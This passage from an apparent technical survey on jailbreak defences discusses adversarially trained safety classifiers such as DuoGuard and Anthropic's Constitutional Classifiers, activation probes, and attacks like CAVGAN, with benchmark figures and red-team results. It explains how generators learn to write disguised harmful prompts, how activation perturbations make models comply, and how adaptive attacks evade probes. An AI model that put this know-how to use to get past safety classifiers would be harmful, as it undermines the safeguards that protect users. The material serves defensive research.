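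The graders found harmful help in 1 of 663 judgments on questions held back until the end, compared with 470 before the repair and 26 for Google's official release. Refusals of harmless requests rose from none to 25 of 348, compared with 8 for the official release. Skye and Eam had told the agent to reject any version that raised such refusals by more than five percentage points. The chosen version passed that check on the development questions, but its refusals rose by about seven points on the held-back questions.

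## Training a classifier on attacks a model has written

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still put a classifier in front of it, and a language model that writes attacks can supply the training data. The systems that do this usually run a loop:

1. A classifier trains on seed prompts that already carry a label, harmful or harmless.
2. A second language model, the generator, rewrites each seed several times. It should keep the meaning, so that each rewrite can take the seed's label.
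3. The classifier labels the rewrites, and a program picks out those where the answer differs from the seed's label.
4. The classifier trains again with these errors added to its data.
5. Training rewards the generator for the rewrites that caused errors, and the loop returns to step 2.

The generator acts as the attacker, but there is no target model. A rewrite succeeds if it gets past the classifier, whether or not it would draw a harmful answer from a chatbot. The loop therefore takes less compute than self-play, but many of the prompts might fail as jailbreaks.

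### DuoGuard

Deng and colleagues built DuoGuard mainly because labelled safety data is scarce outside English. Of their two million seed examples, 81% are in English and the rest are in French, Spanish and German. The generator, an 8-billion-parameter model without the usual refusals, writes eight versions of each seed. The classifier is a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 whose last layer they changed to output probabilities instead of words.

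The classifier's loss for a rewrite $\tilde x$ with label *y* is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim G}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big]$$

where $p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label and *G* is the generator. The generator's reward for a single rewrite is the quantity inside the brackets:

$$r(\tilde x)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)$$

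The classifier tries to lower the generator's reward, and the generator tries to raise it. The reward is about 0.11 if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 1.61 if the probability is 0.2. The reward works the same way for harmless seeds, so the generator also gains by writing harmless prompts that the classifier flags.

The classifier outputs twelve probabilities, one for each category of harm, and its loss adds up the errors on all of them. A harmless prompt should get a low probability in every category.

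#### Training the generator on pairs

The generator learns from pairs of rewrites, as AdvGame's attacker does. In theory the rewards decide how strongly the training prefers one rewrite to the other:

$$P(\tilde x_1\succ\tilde x_2)=\sigma\big(r(\tilde x_1)-r(\tilde x_2)\big)$$

For the rewards of 1.61 and 0.11, this gives a probability of 0.82 that the harder rewrite wins. The working system uses a simpler rule that prefers any rewrite the classifier got wrong to any it got right, and ignores how wrong the classifier was. With a cut-off of one half, a rewrite whose correct label gets a probability of 0.49 beats one whose correct label gets 0.51, although their rewards differ by only 0.04. Rewrites at 0.49 and 0.01 don't form a pair, because the classifier got both wrong.

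#### What the convergence proof covers

Deng and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium and that the two players converge to it, each round shrinking the remaining distance by a constant factor. Their proof lets each player give its best possible response in every round. For the generator, that response is

$$p(\tilde x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(\tilde x)\;p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)^{-1/\beta}$$

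where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the generator before training and *β* sets how strongly the training holds it to that starting point. With *β* = 1, a prompt at 0.2 becomes 4.5 times likelier than before relative to one at 0.9.

The proof also needs a finite number of possible texts, a classifier that never gives either label a probability below some *γ*, and a generator that produces every possible text with at least some probability *α*. Convergence then follows if

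$$\frac{4}{\alpha\,\beta\,\delta\,\gamma^{\,1+1/\beta}}<1$$

where *δ* is a lower bound on the sum that makes the generator's probabilities add up to 1. The authors note that a large enough *β* satisfies this, but "large enough" is very large. If there are *N* possible texts, *α* cannot exceed 1/*N*, and *γ* cannot exceed one half. The condition then requires *β* to be greater than 8*N*. With only 10,000 possible texts, *β* would have to exceed 80,000, and the best response would favour the prompt at 0.2 over the one at 0.9 by just 0.002% more than before training. The experiments used a *β* of 0.01.

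The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only for a generator that hardly learns. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may converge anyway, though the two rounds that Deng and colleagues report are too few to tell.

#### Accuracy, size and speed

The table gives F1 scores, in percent, on six English collections of harmful and harmless text. ShieldGemma is Google's guard model.

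| Collection | DuoGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | ShieldGemma, 2 billion | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 43.4 | 69.4 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 36.8 | 44.8 | 79.0 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 22.3 | 36.4 | 54.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 54.6 | 26.0 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 62.3 | 30.6 | 40.5 |
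| Average | 74.9 | 45.2 | 43.1 | 63.4 |

DuoGuard takes 16.5 milliseconds per input, compared with 57.8 for ShieldGemma and 58.9 for the larger Llama Guard. Its average F1 is between 72 and 74 in French, Spanish and German, on tests that are partly translations of the English ones.

DuoGuard is one-sixteenth the size of Llama Guard 3 and beats it by 11.5 points on average, but the lead falls to about 5 points without RTP-LX, a collection of toxic text. DuoGuard's seed data also includes the training portions of BeaverTails and ToxicChat, so its training reflected how those collections define harm. Both 8-billion-parameter Llama Guards did better on XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful. None of the six test collections adapts to the classifier as a live attacker would.

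The data seems to transfer between models. Deng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on the same examples, and it scored 75.7 in English, against 45.2 for the Llama Guard that Meta built on the same base model. It is less clear how much of this comes from the loop and how much from the large seed collection. The loop's visible gains were mostly in Spanish and German, which had the least seed data. Those gains came from the first round of rewrites, which the generator wrote before any training against the classifier, so additional Spanish and German text could explain much of the improvement.

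### Checking the label of a generated prompt

The loop assumes that a rewrite keeps its seed's label, but the reward favors rewrites that break this assumption. Suppose the generator rewrites a harmful request so loosely that it becomes an ordinary question. A good classifier gives "harmful" a probability of 0.02. Because the label is still "harmful", the generator gets a reward of 3.9, more than twice its reward for the disguised request, which scored 0.2. The classifier then trains on a harmless question labeled harmful, which raises its false positive rate. If a rewrite makes a harmless seed harmful, the classifier learns to let a harmful prompt through.

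Keeping only the rewrites that the classifier appears to get wrong increases the share of wrong labels in the training data. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rewrites no longer match their labels, and the classifier judges 95% of all prompts correctly. It makes genuine errors on 49 of the 980 correctly labeled rewrites. It also judges 19 of the 20 mislabeled rewrites correctly, but these count as errors because it disagrees with their labels. Of the 68 prompts added to the training data, 28% are mislabeled. If the classifier's accuracy rises to 99%, it makes only about 10 genuine errors but still disagrees with the labels on nearly all 20 mislabeled rewrites, so two-thirds of the new data is mislabeled. These numbers are invented, but in general, as the classifier improves, a larger share of its apparent errors are errors in the labels.

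DuoGuard uses several filters against this. The original, untrained generator rates each rewrite from 1 (safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), and the system keeps a harmful rewrite only if it scores at least 3 and a harmless one only if it scores at most 2. It discards rewrites that contain a refusal or differ in length from the seed by more than 200 characters. The preference training also uses the ratings. A rewrite that fools the classifier but has the wrong rating is never the preferred example in a pair, though it can be the rejected one, which trains the generator to keep the label unchanged.

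The weak point is the rater, which is the same 8-billion-parameter model that the generator started from. If that model misclassifies a harmless topic as harmful, it will respond to harmful seeds with harmless prompts about that topic and then approve them. Deng and colleagues do not report how often its ratings match human ratings.

### CHILLGuard's three iterations

*CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DuoGuard's loop to Chinese and labels the seed prompts more carefully. Four language models vote on each prompt, and a fifth, much larger one breaks ties. When three trained annotators labelled a sample of 1,000 prompts, the vote matched their consensus on 86.4%. The annotators agreed closely with one another, and most of the mismatches were obscure borderline prompts, which are the kind the loop searches for.

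The definition of harm comes from Chinese regulations. Its 31 categories include threats to health and privacy as well as content that damages the national image. The method does not depend on which definition the operator chooses.

The training has three iterations:

- **Iteration 0.** The classifier trains on 405,007 seed prompts.
- **Iteration 1.** An untrained generator writes four versions of each seed, and a new classifier trains on the seeds and the rewrites together.
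- **Iteration 2.** The generator trains on pairs that the classifier from iteration 1 has sorted into errors and correct answers. It then writes a fresh set of rewrites, and a third classifier trains on those and the seeds.

The table gives F1 scores on 51,745 test prompts for classifiers of three sizes. The last column gives the scores when the generator is trained with the standard method instead of the paper's.

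| Classifier size | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 2, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 63.8 | 77.4 | 82.7 | 72.6 |
| 4 billion | 79.9 | 85.5 | 89.4 | 88.5 |
| 8 billion | 78.9 | 84.4 | 89.8 | 88.9 |

Iteration 1 adds as many as 1.6 million rewrites to the data used in iteration 0, so the effect of harder prompts can't be separated from that of more data. Iteration 2 replaces those rewrites with new ones, which makes it a fairer test of the trained generator. The gain of 4 to 5 points at this step is better evidence for rewarding the generator than anything in the DuoGuard results. For the smallest classifier, though, standard training of the generator undid part of the earlier gain.

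Yu and colleagues attribute this to the fixed *β*, which holds the generator back equally on easy pairs and hard ones. They let it vary from batch to batch:

$$\beta_M=\beta\,\frac{\sigma(\bar R_{\text{batch}})}{\sigma(\bar R)}$$

Here $\bar R_{\text{batch}}$ measures how well the generator already separates the better rewrites in a batch from the worse ones, and $\bar R$ is its running average. If the batch value is 1 and the average is 0, *β* rises from 0.1 to about 0.15. If the two values are swapped, *β* falls to about 0.07, which lets the generator change more on batches where it still separates the rewrites poorly. Adjusting *β* this way gained only about one point for the two larger classifiers.

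Most of the test resembles the training data, since about 62% of the test prompts are rewrites from the same process that produced much of the seed data, and the same voting models labelled both. On two outside Chinese benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter CHILLGuard classifier scored 73.4 and 77.4. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 58.5 and 59.8 in its strict setting, and 64.6 and 69.1 after training on the CHILLGuard seed data. The remaining gap of 8 to 9 points may come from the loop, though the two classifiers also started from different models. The loop writes only prompts, and when classifying answers instead, CHILLGuard averaged 79.2 against 83.3 for Llama Guard 3.

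#### Rewrites that lost their harm

The vote checks the seeds, while the rewrites produced in the loop appear to inherit the seeds' labels. The original generator scores each rewrite's quality from 1 to 5, but the preference rule is more lenient toward low scores than DuoGuard is. The rule can prefer a poor rewrite that the classifier mislabels over a good one that the classifier labels correctly.

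The paper's examples suggest that some rewrites stopped being harmful. In one, a request for a hateful passage about a religious group became a request to analyse how media stereotypes of such a group fuel prejudice, which could be an essay question. In another, a question about committing a crime at work lost every reference to the crime. Yu and colleagues present these as better disguised than the output of standard training. They also report that a judge model gave their rewrites higher marks, but the marks average faithfulness to the original with naturalness and difficulty of detection, and a rewrite can become more natural and harder to detect by becoming less faithful. A classifier that learns to flag such prompts would also flag real essay questions, and the paper reports F1 scores but not false positive rates.

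#### Aiming for variety instead of errors

A generator can work without feedback from the model it is meant to protect. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a generator in rounds to produce jailbreak-like prompts that stay on a harmful topic but differ from those of earlier rounds, as measured by a model's internal representation of the text. They used the prompts to train defenders, not a classifier. On Llama-3.1-8B, this training cut the success rate of one attack method from 76% to 4% and that of another from 36% to zero. A third still succeeded on 78% of requests, compared with 30% after training on an older, ordinary collection of safety examples from Anthropic.

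### Harmless prompts that look harmful

A classifier can score well by reacting to alarming words. If most of the prompts about poison in its training data are harmful, it will flag a parent's question about which houseplants are toxic. Developers counter this by adding harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. DuoGuard includes medical and legal questions in its seed data and removes some of the harmful examples that contain words such as "kill", so that the classifier cannot rely on those words.

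For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), Ant Group's SingGuard team built a whole training set around such examples. Their classifier protects AI agents, which can run code and send data, against prompt injection, jailbreaks, data theft and similar threats. They gave 74 open models written definitions of 185 kinds of risk and asked for pairs of texts, one risky and one harmless, that share surface features. A second model then labelled every text, and the team dropped those whose label differed from the intended one. A third, larger model checked the rest in the same way. When removing near-duplicates, the team compared risky texts only with risky ones and harmless only with harmless. This kept close pairs with opposite labels, which are the most useful examples. The finished set has 935,405 user prompts, 54% of them harmless.

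This system doesn't reward a generator for the classifier's mistakes, so it lacks the pressure that makes labels unreliable in the loop. It also can't find the classifier's particular weaknesses.

#### One model with a slow mode and a fast one

SingGuard-NSFA first trains a language model to write an analysis of each prompt and then name the risks. It then freezes the model and trains small add-on networks, called classification heads, that use the model's internal representation of the whole prompt to output a probability for each type of risk. Writing the analysis takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds, depending on the size of the model, while the heads take 45 to 57 milliseconds. The team suggests running the heads on all traffic and the written analysis only on what they flag. The analysis can then correct false alarms, but it can't catch attacks the heads miss because it doesn't run on those prompts.

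The heads are almost as accurate as the written analysis at judging whether a prompt is risky. Across four sizes of model, their F1 ranged from 94.1 to 96.4, compared with 94.9 to 97.0 for the analysis. They lose more accuracy when identifying the type of risk. The smallest model scored 80.2 with heads and 88.1 with analysis, and the largest scored 87.4 and 91.5. To cover a new risk, a developer trains one more head without changing anything else. Running 50,000 heads would add only about 9 milliseconds.

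The look-alike pairs worked well on the team's purpose-built test but less well on a second test, which the team assembled from five public collections of attacks on agents. With written analysis, the largest model's precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 4% on the first test and about 33% on the second. The harmless prompts in the second test came from the same attack collections, so many are probably borderline, and ordinary users would trigger far fewer alarms. But the pairs should have prepared the classifier for borderline prompts. The best competing guard model did worse, flagging about 73% of the harmless prompts in the second test.

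### Written rules in place of a reward

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that starts from a "constitution", a written list of rules about what is allowed, such as recipes for mustard, and what is not, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to write many harmful and harmless prompts, along with answers to them. The developers translate this material into other languages and rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks, then train one classifier on prompts and another on answers. They also train both on a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor, to limit false positives. If a new kind of attack appears, they can revise the rules and generate new data.

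#### The 2025 results

The first prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited outsiders to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated total of at least 3,000 hours on it, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

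Anthropic then tested a version of the classifiers that used less compute on 10,000 generated jailbreaks. The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test. In one week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that attacks were easier than they would be in real life, because an automatic grader told participants how close they were and the company did not update the classifiers during the week.

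#### The January 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a flaw in the two-classifier design. Attackers had found ways to make the prompt and the answer look harmless when a classifier read each on its own. The team at Anthropic therefore switched to a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Disguising a request also makes the model worse at the task. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, and 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks.

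The new classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, so the team put a lighter one in front of it. The lighter classifier reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. It can flag freely because a false alarm at this stage leads to a second check, not a refusal. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that Claude computes anyway. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, and the system combines the two scores.

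The table compares the four designs. A high-risk jailbreak is one that gets a model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Cost relative to the old pair | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
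| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single classifier that reads both prompt and answer, and about 29 times less than the old pair. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended on January 1, 2026, the system recorded what it would have blocked, which came to 0.05% of requests. In the table, the old design refused 0.073%, so the rate fell by about a third, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold. The 0.05% also includes refusals of real attacks, so the false positive rate may be lower.

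Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours, and no strategy that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model gives. This is good evidence that the final system is hard to break, and weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the systems that use more compute. At the two-classifier cascade's rate of 5 high-risk jailbreaks in 569,000 attempts, the 198,000 attempts on the final system would have produced 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time. At the old pair's rate, they would have produced one or none about 12% of the time.

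Some attackers are stronger than paid volunteers. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anvil later found serious jailbreaks for Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers within two days.

These classifiers learned from data that followed written rules, whereas DuoGuard learned from its own mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues list automated red teaming, which Anvil later did, as one way to improve the rule-based data.

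## Finding and detecting attacks in a model's internal activations

Anthropic's linear probe takes Claude's activations as input. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations, often several thousand numbers long, for every token (a word or piece of a word).

A linear probe takes the list *h* for one token, usually the last in the prompt, and computes

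$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant and *p* is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. The prompts that get exactly 0.5 lie on a flat boundary between the two groups. Suppose *h* had only two numbers, with *w* = (1, 2) and *b* = 0. A harmful request at (1, 1) would get 0.95. If a disguise moved it to (1, −1), it would get 0.27 and pass as harmless.

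The boundary between harmful and harmless requests is easy to find when the requests are plain. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, got more than 98% accuracy on seven models when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. Disguised requests are harder to separate. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless prompts form separate groups, but that harmful requests inside a tricky story overlap with harmless ones framed in a similar way. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) also reports that a linear boundary separated harmful from harmless requests much less well once both were disguised as jailbreaks.

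### CAVGAN

CAVGAN's attacks are changes to activations, not prompts. Li and colleagues attach two small networks to a language model whose weights stay fixed. The generator *G* reads the activations of a harmful prompt and outputs a change to add to them. The discriminator *D* reads activations and estimates the probability that the prompt is harmless. In general form, the generator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log D(h+G(h))\big]$$

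and the discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log D(h)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log(1-D(h))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log(1-D(h+G(h)))\big]$$

The first two terms train the discriminator to classify ordinary activations, and the third trains it to detect altered ones. If the discriminator gives an altered harmful prompt a 0.9 probability of being harmless, the generator scores −0.11 and the discriminator's third term is −2.30. At a probability of 0.1, the two scores swap. The networks trained on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones.

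The generator can then attack the model by altering its activations while it processes a harmful request, and the model usually answers. The discriminator defends the model by checking the activations of users' prompts. If it flags a prompt, the model answers again with a safety warning in front of that prompt.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and the defence on SafeEdit, a set of written jailbreaks. They used ordinary instructions to measure the effect on harmless prompts. The attack figures below are based on GPT-4o's judgments.

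| Model | Attack through activations succeeds | Written jailbreaks succeed, before → after defence | Harmless prompts not answered, before → after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.9% | 74.9% → 8.9% | 2.0% → 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.4% | 88.7% → 22.8% | 0.4% → 6.4% |
| Mistral-8B | 94.3% | 81.4% → 23.6% | 0.4% → 8.9% |

The attack also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. An older method, which searches for each change mathematically, did better on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama but worse on Mistral, so a trained generator is not clearly the stronger attack method. The defence's average success rate of 84.17%, given in the abstract, covers only Qwen and Llama. With Mistral included, the average is 81.6%.

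The defence blocked more jailbreaks than the two competing methods and refused fewer harmless prompts. Li and colleagues conclude that it does not harm normal use, but a model that fails to answer 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions, which were not chosen to look suspicious, would annoy its users. The discriminator's false positive rate could be higher than this, since a model can answer a wrongly flagged prompt on the second try.

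It is also unclear how much the adversarial game contributes, because the main experiments include no discriminator trained without the generator. Some of the protection must also come from the warning, since the discriminator only controls when the model receives it. SAGE showed how much a fixed instruction can do alone.

### STShield

In *STShield* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model that answers the prompt also labels its own answer by adding one more token, "safe" or "harm". If the token is "harm", the system replaces the answer with a stock refusal. Some of the same researchers built SelfDefend, where a second copy of the model did the checking.

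The attacks exist only during training, and they act on the embeddings, the numbers that stand for each token before the first layer. For each of 100 harmful requests, the system looks for a small disturbance that makes the model comply and also label its answer "safe". It uses the search method that Mądry and colleagues used for images. A judge then checks whether the model really complied, and the model trains on the correct label. The loss for one harmless and one harmful prompt is

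$$L=-\log P_\theta(a,\text{safe}\mid x)\;-\;\log P_\theta(r,\ell\mid e+\delta)$$

*x* is a harmless prompt and *a* is the original model's answer to it. The harmful request has embeddings *e* and disturbance *δ*, and *r* is the model's answer to the disturbed request. The label *ℓ* is "harm" if *r* complies with the request and "safe" if not.

The second term trains the model to repeat its harmful answer and label it correctly rather than to refuse. The operator therefore has to hold back the whole answer until the model has labeled it, but many chat services show text as the model writes it.

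The table gives attack success rates without and with STShield, on 50 harmful requests. Phrase matching is the judge in the first two columns.

| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | 100% → 30% | 100% → 12% | 50% → 0% |
| AdvPrompter | 100% → 34% | 98% → 0% | 20% → 0% |
| PAIR | 36% → 18% | 18% → 2% | 6% → 0% |
| TAP | 28% → 22% | 18% → 2% | 12% → 2% |
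| LLM-Fuzzer | 78% → 28% | 6% → 10% | 22% → 6% |

The only case that got worse was LLM-Fuzzer on Llama-2, by two requests, and the difference disappears when GPT-4 is the judge. Small differences in these tests mean little. TAP's success rate rose from 28% to 58% when Llama Guard was placed behind Vicuna, but a filter that only blocks answers should not be able to raise an attack's success rate. TAP's results probably vary a lot between runs.

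STShield had little effect on performance with ordinary prompts. The models answered 91.4% of 805 normal prompts, up from 89.7%, while scores in a conversation test fell from 6.54 to 6.24 for Vicuna and from 6.26 to 6.08 for Llama-2. The label added about 0.02 seconds to an answer, compared with 0.05 for Llama Guard. When trained without harmless prompts, the model refused everything.

### Attacks that nobody can type

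Both defences need access to the model's internals. CAVGAN reads activations while the model runs, and STShield retrains the weights. A company that can only reach a model through an API can do neither, and would have to use a text classifier.

The attacks also need access to the model's internals. A user of a chat service sends text and cannot directly change the model's activations or embeddings. Only someone who runs the model on their own hardware could use CAVGAN's generator, and that person could also remove the model's refusals through abliteration. The average success rate of 88.85% that Li and colleagues report for their attack is therefore weak evidence about the danger to a hosted model.

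Attacks that disturb a model's activations are quicker to compute than written ones, and training on them doesn't require checking whether a rewrite kept its meaning. But they may not resemble real jailbreaks. Some disturbances produce activations that no text could produce, and a small disturbance stays near the original request, while a written jailbreak can end up far from it.

Neither defence was trained on written jailbreaks, yet both blocked many of them, so some of what they learned transfers. The adversarial disturbances might not be the reason, because STShield's test of training without them also removed every harmful request from the training data. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the disturbances from the effect of the harmful requests.

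### Transfer to new kinds of attack

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested how far internal detection carries over from one kind of attack to another. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts, presumably including the 300 undisguised requests. They trained probes on five open models to predict, from the activations at the prompt's last token, whether the attempt would succeed.

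On the kinds of attack they had trained on, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. When each of the ten most successful methods was held out of training in turn, linear probes averaged 41% on Qwen, 47% on Gemma and 62% to 64% on the two Llamas, but 79% on Mistral's model, which had little safety training. A probe that scores below 50% has learned a rule that is usually wrong for the new attack. Small neural networks did better than linear probes on two models and worse on three.

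Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. As evidence that these features are real, they shifted the models' activations away from what a neural-network probe associated with jailbreak success, which cut compliance with 100 plain harmful requests from 21.0% to 4.8%. But their failure to find a universal feature does not show that none exists, and they say their probes may be too simple to find one.

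### A trace in eight models

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compressed the activations of eight models into a few features per prompt and trained a small classifier to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. The classifier worked well on all eight models, including an abliterated Llama and Mamba, which has a different architecture from the others.

The jailbreak signal also served as a defence. When the abliterated Llama read a prompt, the system skipped the layers where the signal was strongest. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting garbled output as a successful defence, and 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got a proper answer. There is no figure for how many of the jailbreaks would have worked without the defence.

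The two studies can both be right, because they measured different things. All of the attempts in the first study started from a harmful request, and the probe had to pick out those that would work. The 2026 classifier only had to tell a jailbreak from an ordinary prompt, and the jailbreaks that people share online often have obvious features such as role-play and orders to ignore the rules. A detector could be excellent at this and still have no idea which jailbreaks work. (*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which describes another detector of this kind, explicitly leaves out the question of success.)

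Kadali and Papalexakis trained a separate classifier for each model, so their "consistent" result shows that each model separates the two kinds of prompt, but not that one detector works on all of them. Their test jailbreaks came from the same collection as their training jailbreaks, and neither set included attacks written by an optimising search. Kirch and colleagues instead tested on jailbreak methods that they had left out of training.

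#### The effect of familiar data

The choice of test data can account for much of the gap. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on a benchmark built from 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts and measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same collections and 0.912 when each collection was held out in turn, which means the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from about one in 250 to about one in 11. AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models.

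Many of the collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could score well by recognising which collection a prompt came from. Another classifier identified the collection correctly 96.6% of the time. A score of 0.912 is still far better than chance. At the same false positive rate, the probes also outperformed Llama Guard and another text classifier on attacks hidden in documents or aimed at agents.

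Probes performed much worse in *False Sense of Security*. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes caught between 7.5% and 41.7% of the harmful requests in two new datasets. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. The researchers also had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread, for example. The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these altered requests correctly because they had learned how the requests were phrased.

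*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) reports almost the opposite result on the same two collections. Probes on three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, caught at least 96% of the requests. The most likely reason is different training data, which would mean that a probe's failure to transfer often comes from its training data rather than from what the model represents.

### Reading the activations at a better moment

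Doda's probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests. When the same kind of request came inside a jailbreak template, they caught only 72% on Llama, 87% on Mistral and 64% on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They also flagged 23% to 36% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

In every missed jailbreak where Doda could locate the original request, the probe gave a high score at that point and a low one by the last token. Flagging any prompt with a high score at any token caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless prompt. A model of how activations change over the whole prompt caught 97% to 98% of jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless prompts. However, none of the harmless prompts used a jailbreak template, so the method may partly detect the template.

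For models that reason before they answer, the best time to check activations for attacks may be just before the final answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that activations separate harmful from harmless prompts only weakly when the reasoning starts and much more clearly at that point.

A detector can also change the model's task before reading its activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message. They read the activations there, then removed the instruction so that it could not affect the answer. This raised the AUC on held-out collections by up to about 4 points, though the gain was small on Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe already worked well. Asking the model to sort prompts into meaningless classes called A and B helped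 about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign". The improvement fits with the results of Ding and colleagues, who saw jailbreaks move back towards the harmful group when they asked the model to classify them.

These methods help little if an attacker adapts to the probe. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. An attacker who can only send text may be unable to set a model's activations directly, but can still search for words that move them across the probe's decision boundary.

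Anthropic backs up its probe with a stronger classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also recommends using probes alongside text classifiers, in its case to detect requests for help with hacking. It warns that both kinds of detector still perform poorly on prompts unlike their training data.

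## Testing a framework across different models

When one framework supplies both the attacker and the defence, a low attack success rate can mean a strong defence or a weak attacker, and a high rate can mean the reverse. Testers can tell which only by testing each half against opponents from outside the framework.

### A grid of attacks, models and defences

A good test runs attacks from several sources against each of several defences, and repeats this for every target model. The invented example below covers one target. The percentages are attack success rates, except in the last row.

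| Source of the prompts | No defence | Framework's defence | Another team's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework's own attacker | 60% | 4% | 35% |
| Another team's attacker, not used in training | 55% | 22% | 30% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 40% | 18% | 15% |
| Attacker that adapts to each defence | 65% | 48% | 50% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 1% | 6% | 3% |

The 4% failure rate mostly shows that the defence has learned to resist its partner's particular attacks. Those attacks aren't weak, since they break the undefended model on 60% of requests. But the defence fails on 22% of requests from an unfamiliar attacker and on nearly half once an attacker adapts to it. It also refuses six times as many harmless prompts as the undefended model. AdvGame is a milder real case, because its Qwen defender resisted its own attacker better than it resisted an attack that searches for unreadable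 strings.

A held-out attack should be new in its subject as well as its method. If a defence trains on attacks about 50 harmful requests and is then tested on new attacks about the same 50, it may be recognising the subjects. An adaptive attacker needs to learn whether each attempt got past the defence, since otherwise it can only replay what worked on the undefended model. Anthropic's tests with Anvil showed how much results for the same classifiers can differ between replayed attacks, live attacks and real traffic.

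Every attacker also needs the same number of attempts. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent plain harmful requests with no disguise to Vicuna. Within 5 attempts, 58% of the requests succeeded, and within 80 attempts 98% did. A test that gives one attacker 5 attempts and another 80 therefore partly measures persistence. They fix a budget for each group of similar attacks and calculate

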